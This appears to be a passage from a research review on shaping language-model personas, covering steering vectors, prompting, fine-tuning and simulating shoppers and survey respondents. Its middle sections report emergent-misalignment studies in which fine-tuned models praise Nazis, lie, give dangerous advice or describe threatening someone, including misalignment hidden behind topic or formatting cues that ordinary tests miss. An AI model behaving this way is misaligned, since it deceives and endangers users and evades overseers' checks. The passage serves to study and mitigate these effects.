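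In single answers, steering raised the success rate by up to 22.8 percentage points on Qwen2.5-7B and up to 7 on Llama-3.1-8B. Steering at best matched the role prompt on Qwen, and fell about 20 points short of it on Llama. Over 30 turns on Qwen, the steered and prompted roles declined at rates that were not reliably different. On Llama, the steered role stayed below the prompted one throughout.

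Adding a vector at every token does not guarantee that a persona will last. One possible reason is that the vector adds the same amount even as the conversation changes. Suppose the activation's reading along the role direction is 2 early in the conversation, and a vector adds 3 to make it 5. If the unsteered reading later falls to 0, the same vector brings it only to 3. Activation capping with a threshold of 4 would instead raise the reading to 4, however far it had fallen. This could explain why capping held a lowered trait steady over 15 turns in Baines and colleagues' small test. No study has yet compared a constant vector with capping on the same persona and conversations.

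How long a persona lasts also depends on the subject of the conversation. Lu and colleagues found this for the default Assistant, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues found it for prompted characters. Characters fade faster when users ask for practical help than when users interview them, so a method tested only on interviews would seem more durable than it would be in a tutoring app.

*Point of Order* (2025) provides some evidence that fine-tuning keeps a persona more stable than prompting does. It simulates participants in civic meetings and compares how well early and late turns can be attributed to the right speakers. The average change was 0.128 for prompted models and 0.080 for fine-tuned ones, and fine-tuning reduced the change in 12 of 18 comparisons. On one dataset, the prompted speakers became less recognisable over time, with falls of 0.302 and 0.353, while the fine-tuned ones became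 more recognisable, with rises of 0.160 and 0.109.

*Point of Order* attributes the rises to the training data. As a simulated meeting goes on, its transcript looks more like the transcripts the model trained on, so the growing text reinforces the persona instead of diluting it. If this is right, training on long tutoring sessions should produce a more durable tutor persona than training only on single questions and answers.

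### Which results more than one team has found

At least three teams have found that a prompt and a vector together give the strongest persona in single answers. Blas and colleagues' combined method beat both of its parts on 13 of 14 models and scored 5.6% to 21.9% higher than the prompt alone. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues gained 5 to 8 percentage points over the prompt by adding a weak vector, when the text stayed coherent. *DIAL* reported higher persona scores on all six of its models, though with less coherent text. The extra strength may not last, since on Qwen the combination started ahead in the 30-turn conversations but faded to the level of the prompt.

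There is also good support for the finding that a prompt beats an ordinary steering vector once quality counts. Wu and colleagues, Heyman and Vandeputte, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues all found this, using different judges and models from several families. Blas and colleagues' results are the main exception. Their steering beat the prompt on all but three models, and those three all belong to the Gemma family, the only one that *AxBench* tests. Steering may work less well on Gemma, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because ordinary vectors also lost to prompts on Llama and Qwen in Heyman and Vandeputte's tests.

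Other conclusions depend on a single team's test. Only Bas and Novak have shown steering succeed on personality traits and fail on public figures in the same experiment. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues' results for occupations fit that pattern, but they did not test personality traits. Only Berczi and colleagues have found that a short system prompt produces a deeper persona than fine-tuning, and they found this on one closed model. The evidence that fine-tuned personas last longer than prompted ones comes from two teams, but one ran only 20 conversations per method and the other measured whether speakers were recognisable, not whether they kept a trait.

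## What else changes when the persona changes

A developer who makes a tutor more patient doesn't want it to become less honest or worse at algebra. Several methods have had side effects. Expert prompts lowered accuracy on factual questions, training models to be cautious about risk also made them impatient for rewards, and even an adapter meant to leave personality alone changed behaviour. Better tools should remove such effects if traits are separable. But if a model learns whole characters, as in the persona selection model, changing one trait will tend to change others.

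### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's API on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply that contained security flaws the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice when asked about other subjects (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

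The researchers trained GPT-4o on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class. Neither made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, so training on code, even insecure code, is not enough to cause the effect.

How often the model misbehaved depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of about 20% on eight questions that the researchers had selected for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance. The lower figure is a better guide to ordinary use.

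Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model separately on insecure and secure code, with two random seeds, and had it complete 240 neutral sentence openings. One opening was "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code with both seeds.

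Both models have more than 200 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that the effect is consistent only above that size. Other results make a fixed threshold unlikely. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was among the most affected models in the original study. Other researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on bad advice instead of code, and it gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. Insecure code seems to be a weak trigger for most open models, but they can still become misaligned.

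Misalignment also appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill by step 8 of 40 but was still no more misaligned than the same model trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs that otherwise produced misalignment, stopping early kept at least 90% of the skill and avoided measurable misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein could not save copies of GPT-4o partway through training, so they cut its learning rate to 3% of the usual value. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the task performance.

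### The "toxic persona" feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked inside GPT-4o for the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They began by showing that training on data other than code also produces the effect. They wrote datasets of wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on any of them caused more misalignment than insecure code did. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

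Wang and colleagues found the same effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never been through safety training. This is evidence against the explanation suggested by the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, that fine-tuning simply wears away a model's safety training. They also produced the effect in the reasoning model o3-mini through reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score for each answer and had no bad text to copy. The misaligned versions sometimes mentioned a different character in their reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona", which suggests that the training draws on something already in the model.

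To find it, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features. They recorded each feature's average activation on 44 test questions before and after harmful fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 features that showed the most promising increases. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one and kept the ten that made it most misaligned without making more than 10% of its answers incoherent.

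The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona feature, responds to pretraining text in which morally dubious characters speak. It also responds to prompts that ask a chatbot to adopt a persona to get round its safety training. Adding the feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave much better.

Several of the other nine features represent sarcasm or satire. A sarcasm feature made GPT-4o state more falsehoods, while the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not increase falsehoods. Models trained on obviously wrong advice also gave more absurd answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice. The misaligned models therefore seem to draw on a mixture of bad characters rather than just one.

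The change in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. This was partly to be expected, because the researchers had selected the feature in part for rising in misaligned models. Their experiment mixing good and bad training data is a better test of whether the feature can serve as a warning. The feature rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models still scored zero for misalignment. Misalignment became visible at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

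A later study supports the same account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning of four open models strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and jailbreak personas, and weakened features for the assistant's identity. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

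### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

Wang and colleagues repaired a misaligned GPT-4o with very little training. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether such repairs still work when a question resembles the harmful training data. They added a system prompt that asked the model to format its answer as a Python string, which looks like a coding task but has nothing to do with ethics. The table shows how often several models gave misaligned answers.

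| Model and training | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with harmless chats | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code mixed with harmless chats | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless chats | 0.1% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |

Mixing harmless chats into the training data mostly hides the misalignment rather than removing it. Training on harmless chats afterwards removes all but a little of it. The last row shows that one of the original controls causes more misalignment than it first appeared to, at least in GPT-4.1 when the cue is present. The same training caused almost no misalignment in GPT-4o, even with the cue.

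The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which contained both fish and poison. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. The model had apparently learned a second persona that appears only when the topic is related to fish.

This may explain why the toxic persona feature becomes more active before any misalignment is visible. Models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code also misbehaved when the prompt contained the Python cue, so the feature could have reflected a conditional persona that ordinary questions did not trigger. Nobody has yet measured the feature and the conditional behaviour in the same models.

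### A formula for how far a persona spreads

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found a regular pattern in how bad advice spreads, although emergent misalignment looks unpredictable. They fine-tuned five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters: two Qwen models, Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Falcon Mamba, which does not use attention. In some runs, they trained the models to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, such as telling a beginner skateboarder to start with flights of stairs and skip the protective gear. In others, they trained the models to be sycophantic by endorsing users' mistaken beliefs about law or medicine.

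A judge model then measured how often each model showed the persona, both in the subject it had trained on and in new ones such as cooking and do-it-yourself repairs (DIY). The two rates roughly fit the formula

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained subject)

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2, so the probit stretches both ends of the percentage scale. The slope β sets how quickly the persona's rate rises in the new subject as it rises in the trained one. The intercept α sets the rate in the new subject when the rate in the trained one is 50%.

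Suppose earlier runs with medical training gave a slope of 0.6 (close to the measured value) and an intercept of −0.5 (invented for this example) for DIY advice. A developer trains a new model and finds that 90% of its medical advice is unsafe. The probit of 90% is 1.28, and −0.5 + 0.6 × 1.28 = 0.27. Since 61% of the bell curve lies below 0.27, the formula predicts that 61% of the model's DIY advice will be unsafe.

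| Unsafe medical advice | Probit | −0.5 + 0.6 × probit | Predicted unsafe DIY advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.84 | −1.00 | 16% |
| 50% | 0 | −0.50 | 31% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.27 | 61% |

For a given pair of subjects, the five models mostly fall along the same line. Mukherjee and colleagues also fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, which is closer to how a developer would use it. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice, and the typical error was about 10 percentage points, so the prediction of 61% means roughly 50% to 70%. Some predictions were much worse. With training on extreme sports and testing on medicine, OLMo had a slope of 0.16, while the other models had slopes from 0.39 to 0.66.

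Learning rate, training time, weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small) and adapter rank mostly move a model along its line. They change how strongly the model learns the unsafe behaviour, and the rate in other subjects changes with it. In the example, gentler training might cut unsafe DIY advice from 61% to 31%, but it would also cut unsafe medical advice from 90% to 50%. Using a very small adapter, which has few numbers to adjust, did little to narrow the change in Qwen2.5-14B, where the slopes for adapters of every rank were within 0.13 of the slopes for full fine-tuning.

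Schreiber and Goldstein's result with early stopping seems to conflict with this. They found a point in training where the model had nearly all of the skill and no measurable misalignment. Both results could still be right. For example, on a line with an invented slope of 1 and intercept of −3.5, a rate of 93% in the trained subject predicts only 2% elsewhere, while 99.9% predicts 34%. A persona that spreads along such a line would seem to appear suddenly, after the model had nearly mastered the task. The studies measured different behaviours, so this is only a possible explanation.

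The rates also depend on what counts as unsafe. Mukherjee and colleagues' judge flagged 25.4% of a large set of answers, but the stricter rubric from the original emergent misalignment study flagged 4.3% of the same answers. Much of the unsafe behavior that spreads in these experiments is therefore dangerous carelessness, and less of it is the open malice that made the insecure-code result famous. The straight-line pattern held under both rubrics.

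### Training only the late layers

Choosing which layers to train can change the slope. Mukherjee and colleagues froze all but three consecutive layers of each model and repeated the experiments. From medical to DIY advice, the slope was 0.63 when they trained only the bottom three layers, which process the text first, and 0.37 when they trained only the top three. Training the top layers gave the lower slope for all ten pairs of unsafe-advice subjects.

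A lower slope helps only once the model has learned the behaviour well. Suppose both lines have an invented intercept of −0.5. When 90% of the model's medical advice is unsafe, 62% of its DIY advice is unsafe if the bottom layers were trained, and 49% if the top layers were. At 20%, the order reverses, with 15% for the bottom layers and 21% for the top. Actual intercepts can differ, so Mukherjee and colleagues also compared pairs of runs that had reached nearly the same rate in the trained subject. Across all pairs, training the top layers lowered the rate in other subjects by a median of only 2 points. Where both runs had reached at least 50%, it lowered the rate by 28 points.

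The rate of sycophancy was about the same in new subjects as in the trained one, whichever layers were trained. A model that has learned to agree with users about law seems to treat finance as the same situation. A developer therefore can't assume that training the late layers will stop every unwanted trait from spreading to other subjects.

Developers don't always want to contain the effects of training. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, training the late layers again gave lower slopes, so less of a useful skill carried over to new kinds of text. A company training an honest character wants the honesty to spread as widely as possible, so it might do better to train the early layers.

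It is unclear why depth matters. Steering towards unsafe advice worked best in the middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. The layers where a vector most easily brings out a trait are therefore not the ones where training spreads it furthest.

Choosing layers normally requires the weights, so a customer of a hosted fine-tuning service needs a remedy that works through the training examples.

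### Inoculation prompting

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) proposed such a remedy in *Inoculation Prompting*. The developer trains the model on examples with a system prompt that calls for the unwanted trait, then leaves the prompt out when people use the model. For example, a developer whose sarcastic tutoring dialogues are sometimes cruel could add "You are cruel to students" during training, in the hope that the tutor would learn the sarcasm without the cruelty.

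In the simplest test, all the training replies were in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on them normally learns both habits. When "You always speak in Spanish" was added to every example, GPT-4.1 learned to answer in English, often in capitals. When the added prompt was about capitals instead, it learned to write Spanish with normal capitalisation.

Tan and colleagues explain this by how much the model has to change. A model that normally writes English is unlikely to reply in Spanish, so training it on Spanish replies pushes it towards Spanish in general. If the prompt already asks for Spanish, such replies are already likely and training changes the model less. The persona selection model leads to a similar explanation. If the prompt asks for malice, insecure code is evidence only that the character is obedient, so training makes malicious characters only slightly more likely.

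The same method greatly reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets: insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, and a new set in which the assistant states odd tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. All three normally cause some misalignment in GPT-4.1, and the added sentence nearly eliminated it each time. Schreiber and Goldstein report that it reduced the rate in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in their training data, such as writing insecure code, and scored no worse on two knowledge tests than models trained without the sentence.

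The answers about recorder solos are hard to reconcile with the idea that misalignment comes from evidence of malice, because bad taste in music harms nobody. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model still treats these answers as evidence of ill intent. Another possibility is that they sound like someone being contrary or sarcastic, which would fit the sarcasm features that Wang and colleagues found.

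The wording of the prompt matters a great deal. In the insecure-code test, a prompt that called the assistant "malicious" worked almost perfectly, but "You are evil" was much less effective. A prompt about writing code that didn't mention flaws gave no protection. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) points to a likely reason for such failures. Earlier work had found that inoculation works better when the prompt strongly brings out the unwanted trait, but safety training often makes a model refuse. The instruction "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor" brought out more misalignment than the standard prompts did.

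Inoculated models can still show the unwanted trait when something in the input resembles the training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt, then tested it with harmless prompts, such as an instruction to be "maximally truth-seeking". The inoculated model gave misaligned answers under these prompts, but the original GPT-4.1 did not.

In a second experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model later called itself Hitler in 31% of its replies to questions in the format used for those answers. Inoculating it with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" brought this rate close to zero in most runs. But when the researchers put the prompt back after training, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Even "Never adopt any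 unexpected characters" brought out the persona in some runs. The model had apparently associated the persona with the prompt's wording rather than its meaning.

The problem is smaller when the model learns from replies it wrote itself. In a test with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the exact inoculation prompt 11.6% of the time after training on its own replies, and 21.6% after training on another model's. This matters because Anthropic has used inoculation in its reinforcement learning, which probably trains on the model's own replies.

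*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow what triggers the unwanted trait by varying the training prompts. Only examples that contain the trait get the inoculation prompt. Clean examples get neutral prompts, unrelated statements or prompts that say the opposite, so that the model can learn not to react to such text. Like ordinary inoculation, this requires control of the training text but not of the weights.

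### What steering does to other abilities

Steering can also change much more than the intended trait. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered individual neurons in the MLP blocks. For each Big Five trait, they found the neurons whose activity differed most between the high and low ends, then boosted those linked to one end and suppressed those linked to the other. They tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on six benchmarks under each of the ten resulting personas.

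Every persona raised average accuracy by 10.9 to 15.1 percentage points on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions. But all of them lowered it on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, and low extraversion lowered it most, by 39.5 points.

The IFEval result is the reverse of what Ji and colleagues found with persona prompts, which made all eight of their models worse at following strict instructions. Oddly, opposite personalities had the same effect. If being outgoing helped a model follow instructions, being reserved should help less or do harm. The gain may come from disturbing these neurons, whatever the personality, much as Baines and colleagues' control adapter changed behaviour. Steering an equal number of randomly chosen neurons would help test this.

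The gap between the high and low ends of a trait is better evidence, since both ends involve a similar intervention. It averaged about 12 points for openness and extraversion but only 4 for neuroticism. Chen and colleagues compared the direction of these gaps with findings about people, such as the link between openness and intelligence, and the two matched in 14 of 19 cases. If each case were an independent coin flip, at least 14 would match about 3% of the time. But the cases share the same models and benchmarks, so the evidence is weaker than that.

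In a test of five Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, steering affected reasoning and mathematics most in the 7B model. Those effects were close to noise in the 14B model, while the effects on instruction following remained strong. Larger models may be less prone to some side effects, but one 14B model isn't enough to establish a trend.

### Forecasting the side effects of steering

Benchmarks measure only a few abilities, so *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) tests for changes in 67 behaviours, from explaining code to refusing harmful requests. The study used difference-in-means vectors on two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. For each vector that worked, the model answered 96 prompts at five steering strengths, and a judge scored every answer from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours.

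Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. Most of the changes were small, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points, but random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007. Steering tended to make the model either more terse or more elaborate, with more initiative and explanation, and this pattern accounted for 64% of the variation. Reply length explained at most 19% of the effects, so longer replies alone don't account for them. A developer who steers for warmth should therefore check whether the model has also become more long-winded or more eager to act.

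Side effects do not always work both ways. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Comparing the directions of two vectors therefore poorly predicts whether one trait will affect another, because the comparison gives the same result whichever trait the developer steers. The best version of this method explained only 23% of the variation.

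Ong and colleagues' forecast follows the vector through the model instead. A linear map W, learned from ordinary text, estimates how a change at the steered layer will look a few layers later. A probe r, also learned from ordinary text, measures how strongly the later activations indicate a given behaviour. The forecast for a steering vector v is

predicted side effect = (W v) · r

Suppose steering towards warmth adds (1, 0) to the activations, and the map turns this into (0.5, −1) four layers later. If the probe for refusal is (0.2, 0.8), the forecast is 0.5 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.8 = −0.7, so the model should refuse less often. Applying the probe directly to the original vector would give +0.2, which predicts that the model will refuse more often.

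For the 10% of side effects that it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was worse at predicting size. A developer could find the largest changes more accurately by learning which behaviours are easily disturbed in general, but this requires first collecting data from steering many other traits.

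The forecast is useful mainly for deciding what to test before steering a model in a product. It needs only one or two thousand unsteered replies, whereas Ong and colleagues generated roughly 128,000 steered replies per model to measure the effects directly. Like steering, it requires access to the model's activations. The scores it is based on call for some caution, because human raters reproduced the judge's ordering on only four of 15 main behaviours.

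## Imitating particular people: a prompted closed model or a trained open one

A retailer may want to test a sales assistant on simulated customers, and a polling firm may want to estimate how voters will answer a question before paying for interviews. Both need a model that answers as particular people would. They must often choose between describing each person in a prompt to a strong closed model and training a weaker open model on records of what real people chose.

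The retailer needs simulated customers to make the same choices as real ones, and the polling firm needs a group's simulated answers to have the same distribution as its real ones, so sounding like the person is not enough for either. These goals can conflict. Suppose 70% of a group would answer yes, and the model has no information that distinguishes them from the rest. A model that always answers yes predicts 70% of individuals correctly but makes the group look unanimous. If it instead answers yes at random 70% of the time, it reproduces the split but predicts only 58% of individuals correctly on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

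### CustomerSim: shoppers with written requirements

*CustomerSim* (Pruksachatkun, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests models as customers of an online shop with 468 products. It uses 360 customer personas, each with preferences and dealbreakers. The customer model chats with a sales agent, always played by GPT-5.2, and either buys a recommended product or leaves. The researchers determined in advance which products each customer would accept, so they could score decisions without a judge. Decision alignment is the share of conversations in which the customer buys an acceptable product, or leaves when the agent hasn't recommended one.

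With prompting alone, GPT-5.6 scored 0.731, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.723, and Gemma 3, an open model with 4 billion parameters, scored 0.417. The models often bought products that had one of their dealbreakers, and the salesperson's tone influenced them.

The researchers then trained Gemma on conversations about women's clothing only. They began with supervised fine-tuning on conversations rewritten to resemble those of real shoppers. They followed it with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions, sound reasoning and natural wording. The trained model scored 0.652 on the four product categories it had not seen in training. The untrained score of 0.417 also includes women's clothing, where Gemma had already reached 0.812, so the fairer comparison uses only the four unseen categories:

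| Category | Gemma 3, untrained | Gemma 3, trained | GPT-5.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's clothing | 0.373 | 0.571 | 0.603 | 0.597 |
| Laptops | 0.397 | 0.654 | 0.647 | 0.593 |
| Smart watches | 0.390 | 0.602 | 0.897 | 0.880 |
| Games | 0.208 | 0.780 | 0.750 | 0.776 |
| Average | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Training nearly doubled the score on products that were not in the model's training data. Almost all of the remaining gap to the closed models comes from smart watches, and the small trained model did about as well as they did on the other three categories. With only about 70 personas per category, differences of a few points may be chance. Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the gain, raising the score to 0.623 before reinforcement learning.

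Prompting a model to write more like a human shopper could make its decisions worse. Gemma's score fell from 0.417 to 0.249, and the score of GLM-4.6V, another open model, fell from 0.517 to 0.388, while Qwen3's hardly changed. The prompt cut the number of requirements in Gemma's first message from 5.2 to 1.8, compared with about 3 for real shoppers. A customer who states fewer requirements at first probably gets worse recommendations and has to refuse more of them, and lenient models are bad at refusing.

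The customers in this test are invented, so a high score means the model followed a written list of requirements. A real shopper might drop even an essential requirement to get a discount.

### Predicting what real shoppers do

*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used records of 31,865 Amazon shopping sessions. Each model had to predict the shopper's next click, search or exit, given the current page and the shopper's earlier actions. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 4.3% to 17.3%. The best prompted models, DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 11.9% and 11.7%. *Shop-R1* (2025) found the same advantage for supervised fine-tuning on a smaller public dataset, and a further gain from reinforcement learning.

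Training on such records can teach a model habits that a persona description leaves out, such as ending a session without a purchase, which happened in 86% of the Amazon sessions. But the trained model was still wrong more than four times out of five. The prompted models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones might outperform the trained model.

Training may also improve style more than content. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write a real user's next message, rewarding it when a judge found the message hard to tell from the real one. In chat conversations, human raters mistook the model's message for the user's 57% of the time. A judge also rated the model as more like the user than GPT-5 was, as GPT-5 tended to sound like an assistant. But on Reddit, GPT-5's replies were closer to what the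 user had said, perhaps partly because longer replies cover more points.

### Personality Activation Search

Steering can also fit an open model to one person. Zhu, Weng and colleagues (2024) introduced a method for this, Personality Activation Search, in *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models*. They used each person's answers to a 120-item Big Five questionnaire to predict that person's answers to a 300-item one. In a separate test, they used 18 answers about the "Dark Triad" (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy) to predict nine more. Each test covered 300 people chosen to represent a much larger sample.

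The method turns the person's known answers into short texts in which the model answers yes or no when asked whether it agrees with a statement. At every attention head, a small classifier learns to separate the two kinds of text using the head's activations. The method keeps the heads whose classifiers are most accurate on held-out examples and shifts each head's output along its classifier's direction. It then searches for the strength, between 0 and 10, that brings the model's answers closest to the person's, whereas ordinary steering aims only to increase a trait.

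The score is the average distance between the model's answers and the person's on a five-point scale, so lower is better. If the person answers 5, 4 and 2 and the model answers 4 each time, the distances are 1, 0 and 2, and the score is 1. These are the averages across the traits in each test:

| Model and method | Big Five | Dark Triad |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, examples in the prompt | 0.88 | 0.80 |
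| Llama-3-8B, examples in the prompt | 1.19 | 1.73 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 1.49 | 1.84 |
| Llama-3-8B, Personality Activation Search | 0.88 | 1.49 |
| Llama-3-70B, examples in the prompt | 1.04 | 1.58 |
| Llama-3-70B, Personality Activation Search | 0.95 | 1.49 |

The steered 8B model ties with GPT-4o on the Big Five and does far worse on the Dark Triad, although Zhu and colleagues say it outperforms GPT-4o. Its average error on narcissism was 1.85, while a program that always chose the middle answer could never be off by more than 2. The method still clearly outperforms prompting or training the same open model on so little data. The two Big Five questionnaires measure the same traits, so the test shows that steering can fill in a personality profile but doesn't show whether it can predict what the person would buy or vote for.

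### Why a persona prompt produces a typical person

Describing someone in more detail does not necessarily bring a prompted model close to that individual. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) gave two closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, descriptions of 14,000 people from the European Social Survey. They compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with each person's own.

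The correlations were only 0.28 and 0.26, partly because the descriptions contain too little information. Even the average answer of people with the same profile correlates at only 0.44 with an individual's answer. But the models also relied too much on the descriptions. The variation explained by the persona was 62% as large as the total variation in human answers for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini, compared with 19% for the people themselves. Asking the models again did not make up for the missing differences between individuals, because variation between runs was only 12% as large as the human variation that the persona leaves unexplained.

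Models imitate a person more accurately when they have richer information about that person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes an experiment by Park and colleagues that divided a model's accuracy by how consistently people repeated their own survey answers two weeks later. The paper reports a result of 0.74 with demographic facts alone and 0.83 with an interview, though most companies and survey researchers have no such interviews.

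### The neutrality gap

A persona that influences answers too strongly can also spoil a controlled experiment. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* measures this with questions such as the phone-case one, where taste for risk should not affect the choice of colour. The prompt leaves out the user's colour preference, states one, or says explicitly that the user has none. For each version, the researchers switch the taste for risk and measure how much the choice of colour changes:

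S = |P(vivid case | likes risk) − P(vivid case | avoids risk)|

If the model picks the vivid case 70% of the time for a user who likes risk and 40% for one who avoids it, S is 0.30. In the test, any S above 0.15 counts as a shift. A user with no preference need not choose each colour half the time, but the proportions should stay the same.

Across 477 invented situations and five open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters, stating a colour preference left a shift in at most 3.6% of the situations. Saying that the user had no preference left a shift in 37.7% to 76.3%, depending on the model. This difference, the neutrality gap, also appeared in 160 newly written questions, where 51% to 81% still shifted. A test that only states preferences would miss the problem, because the model can pass by choosing the colour it has been told to like.

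The models usually interpreted the instruction correctly. Two of them reported at least 97% of the time that the user had no colour preference, yet colour still affected their decisions. In 60 simulated choices between two investment funds, the prompt said that the brochure colours were random. Switching the persona's risk preference from low to high raised the chance of choosing the volatile fund by 95 percentage points when its brochure was vivid, but by only 69.5 when it was muted. Brochure colour could therefore lead a researcher to misjudge the effect of risk preference by 25.5 points. This difference is an average across five models, two of which showed almost none.

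The unwanted influence enters mainly when the model compares the options, because it attends to the description of risk preference again at that point. Blocking this attention reduced the colour shifts by 72% to 88%, but also removed nearly all of the persona's intended effect on risky choices. Stating a colour preference works because it gives the model a strong reason to choose one option, and that reason outweighs the persona's influence.

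Closed models have this problem too. In all eight models that the researchers tested through an API, a persona's taste for risk changed unrelated choices when the prompt didn't mention preferences about them. Some of those changes might be realistic, since people who like risk may also like bright colours. A change is more clearly an error when the prompt has ruled out any preference. The researchers did not test models trained on human choices, which might learn more accurately which traits go together.

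### Training on survey answers

Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 Americans in 210 experiments for *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. They fine-tuned language models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40. Each training example contained a participant's demographic details, what the participant had read, the question and the answer.

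They measured individual accuracy by how close each prediction was to the person's answer. For groups, they used the Wasserstein distance, which is how far answers would have to move on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, to turn the model's distribution into the human one.

| Model | Individual accuracy | Distance from the human distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 61.2% | 0.203 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 72.9% | 0.174 |
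| GPT-4o, prompted with five examples | 73.2% | 0.161 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, prompted | 72.9% | 0.205 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, supervised fine-tuning | 69.5% | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DPO | 74.0% | 0.181 |

Supervised fine-tuning matched groups best but made predictions about individuals worse, the same conflict as in the yes-or-no example. DPO slightly improved predictions about individuals. The supervised model's distance was 13% smaller than GPT-4o's, but only 6% smaller when GPT-4o had examples in its prompt.

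Training helped much more when the data came from the same experiments. After Llama-3-8B was trained on some of an experiment's conditions, the distance between its predicted distributions and the human ones for the other conditions fell from 0.219 to 0.063. Resampling the human participants gave a distance of 0.090, so the model's error was within the survey's noise.

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) also found that fine-tuning on survey data helps. It reduced the gap between models and human groups by up to 46%, and the benefit extended to new surveys. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) found that trained models performed better on new countries than on new questions.

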